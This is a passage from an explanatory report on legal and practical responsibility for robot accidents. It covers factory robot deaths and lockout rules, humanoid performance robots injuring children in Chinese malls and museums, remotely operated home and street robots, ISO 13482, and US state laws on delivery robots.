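The seat company controls the space around its robots, who enters it, how those people are trained and what tasks they do. If a cart hits someone, the company should know who was on shift, what they had learned about the carts and where the cart was supposed to be going. It could have changed any of this the day before. Arizona State University and Starship could not control who walked behind a delivery robot in Tempe.

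The law also holds the employer responsible by default. Under the EU's 1989 directive on safety at work, employers are responsible for safety in every aspect related to the work, even when they hire outside experts and even though workers have duties of their own. American law also requires workers to follow safety rules, but OSHA cannot fine them. An injured worker therefore knows to approach the employer first, and the employer can argue with the integrator afterwards.

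When someone is hurt on a closed site, the company that should answer for the accident also owns the cameras, keeps the training records and employs the witnesses. A maintenance worker's family usually depends on the employer and government inspectors to find out what happened, whereas a pedestrian hit on a pavement may have strangers' videos to rely on. This makes inspectors important even though everyone's duties in the factory are already written down.

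### How many people have robots killed?

If fences and lockout work as intended, robots should rarely kill anyone during normal production, and most deaths should happen when someone enters the robot's space while the power is on. The available figures broadly fit this, although the death counts differ.

Journalists have often reported that there were 61 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2015. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* attributes this figure to researchers at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research agency for workplace safety. A later NIOSH study, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), counted only 41, even though it covered two more years.

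The extra years cannot explain a lower total, so the difference must come from the method. The national census of workplace deaths had no separate injury code for robots, so Layne searched its short descriptions of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided". He then read the matching cases and kept only those that involved a robot. For example, he dropped a case if the description mentioned robots as part of the worker's usual job but something else had killed the worker. The earlier total probably includes cases that this check would have removed.

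*Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) gives a third, even lower figure of 27 deaths, based on OSHA's incident reports for 1984 to 2013. A lower count is to be expected because OSHA does not investigate every death at work, whereas the census also draws on death certificates, medical examiners and news reports.

The figure of 41 is the best of the three because Layne explains how he got it and checked each case. He thinks it is probably an undercount, since his search would have missed any death whose description used none of his terms. He might have found more by searching for "manipulator", for instance. Even if the true number were twice as high, it would be about three a year. Anandan, writing for the American robotics industry's trade association, compares the robot deaths with the 4,585 people who died at work in 2013 alone. The comparison shows that robots kill few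 workers overall, but it is little help in judging the risk to the small number of people who regularly go inside the cells.

In at least 24 of Layne's 41 cases (59%), someone was doing maintenance on the robot. Layne could identify the kind of maintenance in 17 of these, and 12 of the 17 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These are short jobs that hold up the production line, so workers are likely to be tempted to do them without locking out the robot. In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power.

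The share of deaths during maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. The rise may be due to the descriptions, which grew longer and more detailed over the years, rather than to maintenance becoming more dangerous. Layne treats his percentages as minimums for that reason, and the rise suggests that the true share for the whole period was higher than 59%.

Injuries are far more common than deaths. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019 in which operators were hurt while working with robots, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. Countries are difficult to compare when they record different things. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that American injury records also lack details of how robot accidents happened, which are needed to decide who was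 at fault.

### Who was charged and who paid

The first known death caused by a robot occurred on 25 January 1979, at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Robert Williams, 25, worked with a one-ton robot that fetched parts from storage shelves. The robot was too slow, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, and Williams was getting a part himself when its arm hit him in the head and killed him. The robot kept working, and Layne reports that nobody found Williams for 30 minutes.

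His family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn people that it was coming. After two and a half hours of deliberation, a jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay them $10 million, even though Ford controlled the building and the work. In the United States, the party with the most control over the site often doesn't pay the most, because workers' compensation covers injuries without proof of fault and, in return, employees usually cannot sue their employer. Families who want more than the standard payment have to sue a manufacturer or an integrator instead.

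An employer can still be prosecuted. In June 2016, a robot station stopped at Ajin USA, a car parts manufacturer in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, entered it with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. Nobody had locked out the power, and the robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA proposed penalties of about $2.5 million against Ajin and two staffing agencies. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully breaking the lockout rule and causing her death. The US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to Elsea's estate, and spend three years on probation.

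The assignment of responsibility held up well in that case. The lockout rule made Ajin responsible for the procedure, and the court did not need to understand the robot's software to see that the company had failed. But the rule had been in force for more than 25 years by then, and it did not protect workers in a plant whose managers did not enforce it.

Fault is harder to assign when the dispute is about the design of the cell. Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died in July 2015 at a car parts plant in Ionia, Michigan. According to the lawsuit her husband filed in 2017, she was working in one section of a production line when a robot from the next section entered, tried to load a trailer hitch part into a fixture that already held one, and crushed her head. He alleged that the robot should never have been able to enter her section and that one or more safety systems must have failed.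 He could not know which, so he sued five companies that had helped build or integrate the line, including the robot manufacturers FANUC and Nachi.

His lawyers needed the design documents to find out which of the five was at fault, since he could not have learned this from a fence or a list of duties. This kind of need is one reason EU law requires a technical file. If a single integrator were responsible for the whole cell, there would at least be one company that had to explain why a robot could cross from one section into another.

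On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, seized a man in his forties and pushed him against a conveyor belt, killing him. The robot was used to lift boxes of peppers onto pallets and apparently misidentified him as a box. The news agency Yonhap reported that he worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor before a test run. He was an outsider at the plant, but he probably understood the robot better than anyone else there. Police said they would investigate the plant's safety managers for possible negligence.

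The managers controlled the space, but the man's employer had trained him and sent him there. An investigator would ask whether the plant had a procedure for cutting the power, whether anyone had told him about it, and whether he could have tested the sensor with the power off. Depending on the answers, either company or both could be responsible.

A pending claim in the United States raises the same question about the plant owner and the manufacturer. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, sued Tesla and FANUC for $51 million, in a case the press reported in 2025. He alleges that a FANUC robot at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, struck him and knocked him unconscious in July 2023. He says he was helping a colleague remove a motor from its base when the arm suddenly moved, driven partly by a heavy counterbalance. If his account is accurate, switching off the electricity would not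 have made the arm safe, because a counterbalance can store energy without power. The lockout rule covers stored energy, but workers can release it safely only if the manufacturer has told their employer where it is stored and how to release it.

In all these cases, someone was inside the robot's space for a work-related reason, and the plant's operator was easy to identify. The disputes were about how to divide the blame between that company and the others. On a closed site, then, it is easier to tell whom to approach than who was at fault.

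### Where the closed site opens up

Factories are now removing some of the fences. In a collaborative application, people work directly with the robot, for instance by holding a part while the arm drives in the screws. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes the requirements for such work, which were previously in a separate document. Nelson Shea stresses that a robot cell does not need a fence if light curtains, scanners or the robot's own safety functions protect people. Her employer sells collaborative arms, but the standard does allow this.

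Without the fence, safety depends much more on the robot's settings. Suppose the seat company replaces its welding arm with a collaborative one that fits screws, and the integrator sets a speed at which a collision would only bruise someone. Six months later, a technician raises the speed by 20% to meet a target. The arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so it is now 44% higher, but the cell looks the same. OSHA's manual suggests checking the checksum of the safety settings, a short number that changes if any setting does. In an unfenced cell, somebody should probably check it every day, and a named person should have to approve each change.

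The danger also depends on the tool. OSHA warns that even an arm that can lift only three kilograms can be part of a very dangerous application. It could be holding a knife, for example. According to ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, the revised Part 1 divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions and includes a test of the maximum force for Class I. This helps buyers compare arms, but the integrator still has a duty to assess what the arm is holding.

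A fence keeps a worker's whole body away from a robot arm, but sensors that replace the fence also have to detect smaller parts of the body, because someone working beside the arm may have only a hand in its way. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA, concludes that guards and collision avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs and fingers, and that measures to limit the harm after contact should focus on finger amputations.

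Mobile robots pose a different problem because the dangerous area moves with them. They accounted for only seven of the 41 deaths in Layne's study, but most of the 41 date from a time when factories had few mobile robots. In one case, a worker was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him.

Lockout is more complicated for a battery-powered cart. The cart has no wall switch, so the worker has to disconnect its battery, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an easily accessible device for this. She also has to pick the right cart out of a row of identical ones. Disconnecting the battery disables only that cart, and the fleet software may send another one past her while she works in the aisle, so somebody must also close the aisle to the rest of the fleet.

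The American standard for industrial mobile robots now has three parts, according to ANSI. Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer, Part 2 covers adapting it to a particular site and operating whole fleets, and Part 3, added in 2026, sets out what users have to do. It would make sense for the fleet's integrator to answer for how the robots behave together, since each robot's manufacturer may know only its own product.

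Contractors weaken the idea that one employer controls everything. OSHA's manual describes a service company's employee who came to clean the reflector of a light sensor and did so while a robot was in automatic mode. The dirty reflector had kept the robot stopped. Once it was clean, the sensor signalled that the way was clear, and the robot resumed its program and hit him.

American law requires the site's employer and the outside firm to tell each other about their lockout procedures. This works only if the contractor who enters the cell hears about them. It would be safer for one of the site's own employees to meet every contractor at the gate, put the first lock on the switch and stay until the work is finished.

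Renting a robot makes responsibility harder to assign. The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026), an article by the law firm Foley Hoag, describes "robotics-as-a-service", in which a supplier places a robot at the customer's site and monitors, updates and maintains it remotely. As with the hospital's rented robot, an update can change how the machine behaves. The article advises companies to settle in their contracts who insures the robot, pays for injuries and gets access to the data after an accident. A sensible employer would also add a right to refuse updates.

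Humanoid robots combine several of these problems because they are mobile, may work near people, and for now often need the manufacturer's engineers to look after them. In November 2025 the Californian company Figure said its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In January 2026 Hyundai said it planned to use Atlas, a humanoid from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at its plant in Georgia from 2028.

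Even lockout needs rethinking for humanoids, because a standing one falls when its power is cut. A maintenance worker would first have to get it to sit or lie down, or hang it from a frame, and until then she is standing next to a heavy machine that is still powered. The plant's written procedure has to cover those few minutes, and the employer needs information from the manufacturer to write it.

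A manufacturer may not always disclose what it knows about a robot's risks. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025. He alleges that it dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denies this and says it dismissed him for poor performance. If he is right, the person responsible for the robots' safety lacked the authority to ensure it, and a factory that relied on Figure's own assessment would have had no easy way to find out.

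## Why is it harder when robots work among the public?

The seat company could put a fence round its welding arm and decide who went through the gate. Suppose a shopping mall hires a humanoid robot to dance and perform martial arts kicks for ten minutes at the opening of a new shop. The humanoid is weaker than the welding arm, but the mall lacks most of what made the factory's duties easy to assign. In People's Daily in October 2026, the head of a company that makes specialised robots said that industrial robots mostly stayed on specialist sites with trained operators, whereas some of the customers who now use robots in malls and at tourist sites neglect safety rules or train their operators too little.

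### What the mall cannot control

A mall that hosts a dancing robot owns the floor and can put up a barrier, but it can't keep the public away, because the show is meant to attract them. Children rarely try to climb into a factory's welding cell, but they will try to touch a dancing robot. A company that sends out a delivery robot doesn't control the pavement it travels on.

The factory's rule for placing a light curtain shows roughly how much room the mall would need. If someone approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the robot takes three seconds to break off its routine, the barrier must be at least 4.8 metres from anything the robot can reach, and further if the robot moves around the stage. That distance is enough only if the robot gets the order to stop as soon as someone crosses the line. A light curtain sends the order automatically, but with a strip of tape, an employee has to notice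 the person first. An excited child also runs faster than 1.6 metres per second.

The seat company can train everyone who works near its robots, but the mall can train only its staff and has to rely on parents to look after small children. In March 2024, a serving robot knocked over a three-year-old who was running around a restaurant in Chaozhou, in southern China, and cut the child's left eyebrow. The restaurant said its staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch the child. According to People's Daily, a court found that the child's guardian had been careless, but that the restaurant had not proved it did enough to protect its customers, and it made the restaurant bear half the loss. The ruling seems fair, although it gives other restaurants little idea of what would have been enough.

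A performing robot has a fixed task, since it often follows a routine that somebody programmed in advance. The surroundings in the welding cell are also fixed, so the integrator can work out beforehand what the arm might hit. In the mall the surroundings change, and the routine still includes a kick even if a child steps into its path.

Consent is also weaker in public places. The seat company's workers know that they work near robots, and the company pays them to do so, though a temporary worker who needs the wages may not feel free to refuse. A shopper has not agreed to anything. Somebody who stops to watch the show perhaps accepts a small risk of a bump, but a five-year-old cannot meaningfully accept any risk, and a pedestrian on the same pavement as a delivery robot has not chosen to be near it.

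### Five parties and one robot

An injured factory worker knows to approach the employer first. If a humanoid robot injures someone while performing a martial arts routine at a mall, six parties might share the employer's role: the investor who owns the robot, the firm that rents it out, the mall that hosts the performance, the software company that wrote the routine, the freelancer who operates the robot by remote control (perhaps from another building), and the manufacturer.

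The party that knows about a danger often can't remove it. In a mall, for example, the software company knows how far the robot's foot travels in a kick, but the mall decides where to put the barrier. The mall also chose the floor, so an operator who sees that it is slippery may not be able to change it.

In December 2025 a humanoid robot at a restaurant opening in Hangzhou lost its balance on a red carpet and fell onto a drinks machine. The organiser blamed the rental firm for operating it badly, and the firm said it had asked for level ground in advance. Their contract did not cover the point, so they privately agreed to share the loss, according to a July 2026 report in Legal Daily, a Chinese newspaper. Liu Xiaocheng, who works for a rental firm in Shandong province, told the newspaper that his company's contracts cover matters such as payment and the length of the show but seldom deal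 with responsibility for accidents. Some customers also rent the robot without an operator, which makes a shop, possibly for a single afternoon, both deployer and operator.

Zhang Li, a law professor in Chongqing, suggested to Legal Daily that the rental firm would usually be responsible for mistakes by the operator it sent, the organiser for a bad floor or a missing barrier, and the manufacturer for a defect or an inadequate warning. This division is sensible, but it works only once somebody has established the cause. If an unstable robot falls off an uneven stage into a crowd that is standing too close, all three have contributed.

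### The mall in Linyi

One morning in March 2026, four humanoid robots were performing on a stage at a mall in Linyi, Shandong. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep away, but some children climbed over it to touch the robots. One robot was in the middle of a martial arts sequence, and its leg hit a boy who had crossed the cordon.

Liu, whose company ran the show, told Legal Daily that once the robot had received a command, it could not promptly stop performing. The staff had noticed the danger and even warned people, so the second of the three conditions for accountability held reasonably well. The third condition did not hold, because once the sequence was under way, the best the staff could do was pull the boy back. Liu's firm had an interest in describing the kick as unstoppable, but if his description is accurate, the staff should have halted the show as soon as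 the first child approached the cordon.

An emergency stop might not have helped much in Linyi, since it can make a humanoid fall over and there were children beside the robot. Zhu Haifeng, a manager at the testing company TÜV SÜD, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in November 2026 that running up to the robot to reach the button increases the danger, and that many humanoids now have no such button. With a remote stop, nobody would have to run up to the robot, but it could still fall.

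The rental firm went with the boy to hospital and paid all his medical and nutrition costs, but this does not show that the firm was mainly at fault. Liu said rental firms usually accept full responsibility to avoid disputes and keep their customers. The payment helped the boy's family, but it also removed any need to ask whether the mall should have used a solid barrier, or why the manufacturer supplied a robot that was so slow to stop.

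### The science museum in Xiangyang

On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten class was standing around a humanoid robot at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, when the robot's foot hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth. The Ziniu News report *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落 赔偿金额中未来美容修复成争议焦点* (紫牛新闻, 2026) gives the account of her mother, who later watched the museum's security video. An employee steered the robot towards the children, and it took two more steps forward, raised a leg and spun round. The girl had been standing still. She lost four baby teeth in all, and her lip needed stitches.

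According to Wang, there was no barrier or cordon to keep the children back, and nobody was assigned to watch them. The person best placed to prevent the kick was the operator, a full-time employee of Hefei Anda Exhibition Technology, which runs the museum's robot shows. A museum official said he "did not properly judge the safe distance", according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her at Hubei Science*. The kindergarten's teachers could have moved the children back only if somebody had told them what the robot was about to do.

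The museum said that the robot was still in rehearsal and that this was not a scheduled public performance. This hardly helps the museum, since a factory would not let children stand around a robot it was still testing. Wang disputed the museum's account, saying that the class had come specifically to see the robot. She also produced a video from two months earlier in which the museum's director invited the public to dance with robots.

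The organisations involved disagreed about who should answer for the injury. The museum blamed the operator, whom Anda employed. Anda offered the family 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) on top of the medical costs, but as "humanitarian aid", not as compensation it owed, according to Yicai's *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (第一财经, 2026). The kindergarten cooperated with the family but took no clear position on its own responsibility. The family wanted 150,000 yuan, mainly because the girl may need years of treatment for her scar. The museum objected that nobody yet knew which treatments she would need.

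Wang also asked repeatedly for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's operating log and any investigation report. When Ziniu News published its story on 23 August 2026, she had received none of them. She could see on the video what the robot had done to her daughter, but not whether the operator had pressed the wrong button or had never learned how far the robot kicks. A company that has trained its operators properly can produce the records in an afternoon, so nine months of silence is at least suspicious.

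Four days after the story appeared, Anda said it had settled with the family on terms it would not disclose. A local government department said the parents were satisfied, Yangcheng Evening News reported. The two sides had failed to agree since November, so the publicity probably helped. Anda told reporters that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, made the robot. When they asked whether Anda had modified it, the company answered only that it provides operating services, so it is unclear who programmed the kick.

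### The amusement park in Urumqi

A video of a robot kicking a boy in Xinjiang spread in June 2026 with little information about its source. Sing Tao Headline's *機械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (星島頭條, 2026) identifies the place as an amusement park in the Urumqi Botanical Garden and the robot as a Unitree G1. The robot was punching and kicking across a mat, with children close around it, when it turned suddenly and kicked a boy of about six, who doubled up in pain. According to Taiwan's Liberty Times, this happened on 1 June, Children's Day in China, and the performance area had no cordon.

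The boy's parent said that a park manager was controlling the robot, so the manager could presumably have stopped it or kept it further from the children. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01, the parent also said that the staff did not react, and that the park would probably have denied everything if another visitor had not provided a video. The parent went to the police and later said that the boy was all right. Most of this comes from one mainland newspaper, the Dahe Daily, whose report several other outlets repeated. The video confirms the kick, but the only evidence that a manager was controlling the robot is the parent's account.

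The park responded publicly with a series of joke videos. In one, the robot wore a sign admitting that it was wrong and blaming its master, the legendary martial artist Zhang Sanfeng. The park also wrote, in the robot's voice, that the robot was the culprit, and advertised that the martial arts shows continued all day. This resembles a worry behind the British principles, that people might blame a robot for harm its user had caused. When the Dahe Daily telephoned the park, someone hung up. The local tourism office referred the newspaper to the city's gardens bureau, where staff said the person in charge was busy.

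The park was apparently both venue and operator, so responsibility was simpler to assign than in Xiangyang, but nobody would accept it publicly. A factory can be just as unhelpful, but an inspector can demand its lockout procedure and training records. Luo Sikai, a lawyer in Fujian, told Yicai in September 2026 that police in China issue a formal finding of responsibility after a car accident, but there is usually no independent body that people trust to do this after a robot accident. If the parties can't agree, the injured person has to sue.

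Accidents can also have causes other than an operator's mistake. In February 2026 a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path at a shopping plaza in Chengdu, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered bruising. Again there was no physical barrier, according to China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (中国新闻周刊, 2026). The people running the show could have put up a fence without foreseeing a software fault.

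### An hour or two of practice

A former robot rental worker, whom Yicai calls by the pseudonym Li Tian, said that people who operate robots at shows need no certificate, unlike drone pilots. He estimated that a quick learner could master a common model's controls in an hour or two. An amusement park manager similarly told China Newsweek that anyone who can afford a robot can go into the business, and prices are falling. One leading manufacturer's humanoid cost 99,000 yuan in 2025, and some newer models cost less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,500).

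An operator cannot learn in an hour how far the robot drifts across a carpet in three minutes, or what a group of four-year-olds will do when the music starts, though an hour is probably enough to learn which button makes the robot kick. The park manager said his park uses four regular operators, has a safety officer at every show and moves the audience back before any large movement. He said such precautions depend entirely on self-discipline. He knew of no common standard for how far back people should stand, so operators cannot tell whether they have done enough.

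Operators have long made simple mistakes at the controls. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in November 2016, an exhibitor's employee pressed "forward" instead of "back" and drove a robot into a glass panel, which broke and cut a visitor's ankle. The manufacturer said that the robot's visor had been open, which switched off its obstacle sensors, and that the employee had then failed to stop it in time. Training should cover both points. A better design would also prevent the robot from driving at normal speed with its sensors off, so that a confused employee could do less harm.

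In public places, the person operating a robot is sometimes a child. In June 2026 a robot dog hit a two-year-old girl outside a robot shop in Wuhan and hurt her forehead. Her family says that another child was controlling it and that no employee warned them. A shop assistant told People's Daily that staff normally stand beside children who try the robots, but did not know exactly what had happened that day. The shop plans to add a fence. It would be unreasonable to hold the other child accountable, so responsibility has to lie with the shop that let a child use the controller, even though none of its staff were steering.

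Li wants robot operators to be licensed, as drone pilots are. Zhou Di, an engineer on a Chinese government list of technical experts, recommends solid barriers for kicks and arm swings, compulsory limits on the robot's force and range of movement, and a stop button within reach. His measures would probably prevent more injuries than a licence, because they still work when the operator misjudges the distance. Beijing has begun a trial in one development zone, where robots need approval to perform commercially and the venue must provide a safety officer and an electronic boundary.

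### Robot dogs and the unidentified operator

People in Hong Kong have begun walking robot dogs in the street, and the person in control could be somewhere else, whereas in the Chinese performance cases the person with the controller was in the room. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes a cyclist in Tseung Kwan O who braked hard to stare at a robot dog and almost caused a crash with another bicycle, although the robot didn't touch anybody. An out-of-control robot stepped on the foot of Francis Fong, honorary president of a local technology federation, who compared it to being hit with a hammer.

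Hong Kong has no law specifically about robots. The owner of a robot dog that injures a passer-by may have to pay compensation, particularly if the owner was controlling it at the time. The barrister Albert Luk said that prosecution is harder if the robot was acting by itself. He added that someone could steer a robot anonymously from elsewhere, even another country, which would make an investigation almost impossible.

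Suppose a robot dog trips an elderly woman outside a station and runs off. If its owner was walking behind it, she can ask for his name, but if somebody was steering it over a mobile phone network, witnesses can describe only the robot. The police may find out who bought the dog, but the buyer can claim he had lent it to a friend, and the friend can claim someone else had the password. The manufacturer's server may have recorded who was connected, but if the manufacturer is abroad, the police will need that country's help to get the record. There may be no record at all if the dog receives its commands directly from a controller.

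A number plate would help, as the drafters of the British principles proposed. China has begun giving humanoid robots a similar form of ID. World Journal's *中國2.8萬台機器人拿到身分證 出事能迅速追溯責任* (世界新聞網) reports that more than 28,000 have received a permanent 29-digit code, with a country code, four digits for the manufacturer, six for the model and 17 for the individual machine. The scheme is meant to track each robot from the factory to the scrapyard.

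The code identifies who built the robot, but not, by itself, who was controlling it at a particular time. For a privately owned car, the registered keeper is usually a good guess, but a rented humanoid may have a different operator every day. The rental firm would have to record each hire, and the robot each login. A Hong Kong legislator, writing in HK01, wants high-risk robots to be registered and to keep records of software updates, sensor data and important decisions, so that investigators need not rely on the company's own account. He doesn't mention recording who was in control, which would be the most useful record for the woman outside the station.

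### A remote worker in the living room

Some humanoid robots for the home come with a remote operator. The American-Norwegian company 1X Technologies sells one called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. According to a product liability lawyer's article on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal commentary, NEO ships "at roughly 60-70% autonomy". A person in California with a virtual-reality headset does the rest, and can see into the buyer's home. It is unclear from the article whether the percentages refer to hours or tasks. The difference matters because the tasks that need a human are presumably the difficult ones.

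A home robot might get stuck while carrying a pan of hot water across a kitchen, so a remote operator takes over. A guest moves her chair, the robot bumps into it and the water scalds her. If the operator was steering, his employer should normally be responsible for his mistake. If the robot had just taken back control, the software may be at fault. If the householder told the robot to hurry, he may share the blame. The supplier of the AI model and the company that put the whole system together could also be responsible. The guest needs to know who or what was in control when the robot hit her chair, and only the robot's log can show this.

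The householder takes the employer's place in this arrangement but has little of the employer's power. He decides where the robot works and who visits, but he cannot inspect the software, and he neither chose nor trained the person in California. He can at least read the contract before he buys, whereas his guest has agreed to nothing and may not realise that a stranger can watch her through the robot's cameras. It would be reasonable for the robot to show a clearly visible light whenever a human is connected, and for the company to record each handover.

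A remote operator can also make a home robot safer. He may recognise that a pan is hot, or that the shape on the floor is a baby and not a cushion, when the software cannot. But he can do this only while he is connected. If the robot has to request help, it relies, like a Waymo car, on its own software to recognise that something is wrong.

### When stopping is the danger

A robot that stops on a pavement can endanger people, whereas in a factory stopping is nearly always safer than moving. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street near the campus when she found a Starship delivery robot standing on the kerb ramp. She needed the ramp to get out of the road before the traffic started to move. She wrote in Bloomberg's CityLab the following month that she had to force her chair up onto the pavement. The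 university paused its trial of the robots after she complained.

The robot was waiting, as engineers usually want robots to do in uncertain situations, and had not hit anyone. A waiting robot is at most a nuisance to someone who can step over a kerb, so a test with able-bodied pedestrians would not have revealed the problem. The manufacturer could have marked kerb ramps on the robot's map as places where it must never wait.

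A stop button would not have helped Ackerman, because she needed the robot to move. In a factory, she could have called to the supervisor across the floor. On the street, she had only a few seconds and no quick way to reach a remote employee who could steer the robot aside. A telephone number on the side of the robot would have been too slow to get her out of the road, though it would help someone who wants to complain the next day.

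Trudy Perez's lawsuit over the Tempe collision concerns a robot that allegedly moved when it should have stood still, while Ackerman's complaint concerns one that failed to move. A remote supervisor who watches only for collisions would miss a robot that is wrongly standing still. Starship would need to alert supervisors whenever a robot waits too long on a crossing or a ramp, and give them the authority to move it.

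### What ISO 13482 requires

ISO 13482 is the service-robot counterpart of the factory standard ISO 10218. The 2014 edition covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servant robots, which fetch and carry things; physical assistant robots, which help people walk or lift; and person carriers. It excludes toys, flying robots, medical devices and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres per hour. ISO's revision extends the standard to service robots more generally.

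The manufacturer must assess the risks and deal with them in a set order. It should first remove a hazard by design, for example by rounding a sharp edge or using a weaker motor. If that isn't enough, it adds protective measures, such as a limit on speed or force, or a sensor that triggers a stop. It may rely on warnings and instructions only after these steps. The standard also covers hazards that rarely arise in a welding cell, such as a robot making a wrong decision, losing track of where it is, or coming up quietly behind someone who hasn't noticed it.

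The 2014 edition is of limited use for the dancing humanoid at the mall, because performing is not one of its three types of care and the standard is mainly about how manufacturers design robots. It gives a manufacturer good reasons to limit the force of a kick, but the mall still has to decide where to put the barrier, and the rental firm has to choose and train the operator. The American factory standard has a separate part for users because the same problem arises in factories. People's Daily noted that China has national standards for general robot safety and for household service robots, but the park manager who spoke to China Newsweek did not know how far from a robot a child should stand.

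### Light and slow robots

Many service robots are far less dangerous than a humanoid that does martial arts. A 35-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has about 39 joules of kinetic energy. A cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kilograms together and moving at 5 metres per second have about 1,125 joules, nearly 30 times as much. Cities let cyclists ride close to pedestrians, so it would be odd to treat a small delivery robot as a greater threat, or to require constant human supervision of a robot vacuum cleaner.

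One of the argument's two weak points is that a person's injuries depend on more than the robot's energy. A gentle push at ankle height can make an elderly person fall, and most of the harm then comes from hitting the ground. The Chaozhou serving robot was not performing kicks when it cut a child's eyebrow.

Second, a slow robot can have fast limbs. If a humanoid's foot and lower leg together weigh 3 kilograms and swing at 5 metres per second, they carry about 38 joules of kinetic energy. That is almost as much as the whole 35-kilogram robot carries at walking pace, and the toe of one foot may deliver all of it. Limiting the robot's walking speed does not reduce the energy of a swinging leg. Zhou told Yicai that many shows do not reduce the robot's force or range of movement, because the organisers want an impressive performance.

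Newspaper reports don't show how common such injuries are. They mostly cover accidents that somebody filmed and leave out the shows where nothing happened, of which there must be many in a country with some 153,000 businesses connected with robot rental. The American figure of 41 robot-related deaths covers only people who died at work, so it would not include a child on a school trip. Experts quoted by China Newsweek want accident reporting to be required for robots in public places. A regulator could then at least compare serving robots with humanoids, instead of making one rule for both.

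A deployer can remove the most obvious danger before those figures are available. The Xiangyang museum still puts on shows with its Unitree robot. According to an employee, by late August 2026 the robot generally danced and could make a few simple gestures.

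## Whom does the law name as responsible for a robot in a public place?

After the robot in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl, the organisations involved could not agree on who should be held responsible. A law that named the responsible party in advance would have left them less to dispute. Lawmakers have written such laws for delivery robots, driverless cars and drones. Some name a human being and others name a company, which affects what happens when a supervisor misses something.

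### Delivery robots in the United States

Many American states have laws on "personal delivery devices", robots that carry goods along pavements. Under the Texas Legislature's *Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws* (2019), only a business may run such a robot, and the business counts as its operator under traffic law while it is running. If the robot fails to give way to a pedestrian, the police can fine the business without finding out whether software or an employee was steering.

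An employee becomes the operator only by controlling the robot outside the scope of the job, for instance by driving it for fun after work. Someone who only orders a delivery or sends the robot off is not the operator, so a restaurant doesn't become one by loading the food and dispatching the robot. The business must also be for-profit, so a charity that wants to deliver hot meals by robot would apparently have to hire a company.

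The same Texas chapter names a human being, the user, as the operator of a "mobile carrying device", a robot that carries a load and must stay within 25 feet (about 8 metres) of its user. This is sensible, because someone that close to a robot can see it and stop it.

For delivery robots, the company must have a human agent with "the capability to monitor or exercise physical control over" the robot's movement. An agent who can watch the robot but can't stop it meets this requirement. Read literally, so does an agent who could watch the robot but isn't watching it. Another section requires monitoring or control, but only as the first section provides, so it too requires only the capability. A court might read the law more strictly.

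The Iowa Legislature's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2021) uses nearly the same language but requires more. The agent must be able to monitor the robot and take control of it remotely while it is running. The company must also ensure that an agent actually monitors or controls it, and commits a misdemeanour if it doesn't.

Arizona, where Trudy Perez fell, follows the Texas wording. The Arizona State Legislature's *Operator* requires only a human agent who is "capable of monitoring or exercising physical control", although news reports about her lawsuit describe a duty to monitor delivery robots actively. Her lawyers would struggle to show that Starship violated that section, even if nobody was watching the robot, but they can still argue that it was careless to leave a robot unwatched near people.

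Other states differ on who the operator is. The Louisiana State Legislature's *Operator of personal delivery device* names the company as the operator, as Texas does, but requires the company's agent to be trained as well as capable. In Utah, according to the text on FindLaw, the operator is the employee or agent who actively controls or monitors the robot. Utah's law also covers robots that can run without active control or monitoring, so an unmonitored robot may have no operator in this sense, although the company may have other duties. The Maryland Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices* defines the operator as "an entity or its agent". That wording covers more situations, but it lets the company and its employee blame each other.

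Texas and Iowa both require the kind of number plate that the British principles call for. In Texas, each robot must carry its owner's name and contact details, along with a unique number. In Iowa, the name must be the operating company's. The difference matters when the robot is rented, because an injured pedestrian in Texas might reach a leasing firm that doesn't know where the robot was that day.

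### What these laws leave out

Neither Texas nor Iowa limits how many robots one agent may cover. One employee could be the human agent for a hundred robots, as long as he could monitor or control each one. Iowa requires the agent to actually monitor the robots, which is harder with a hundred of them, but its law doesn't specify how often he must look at each one.

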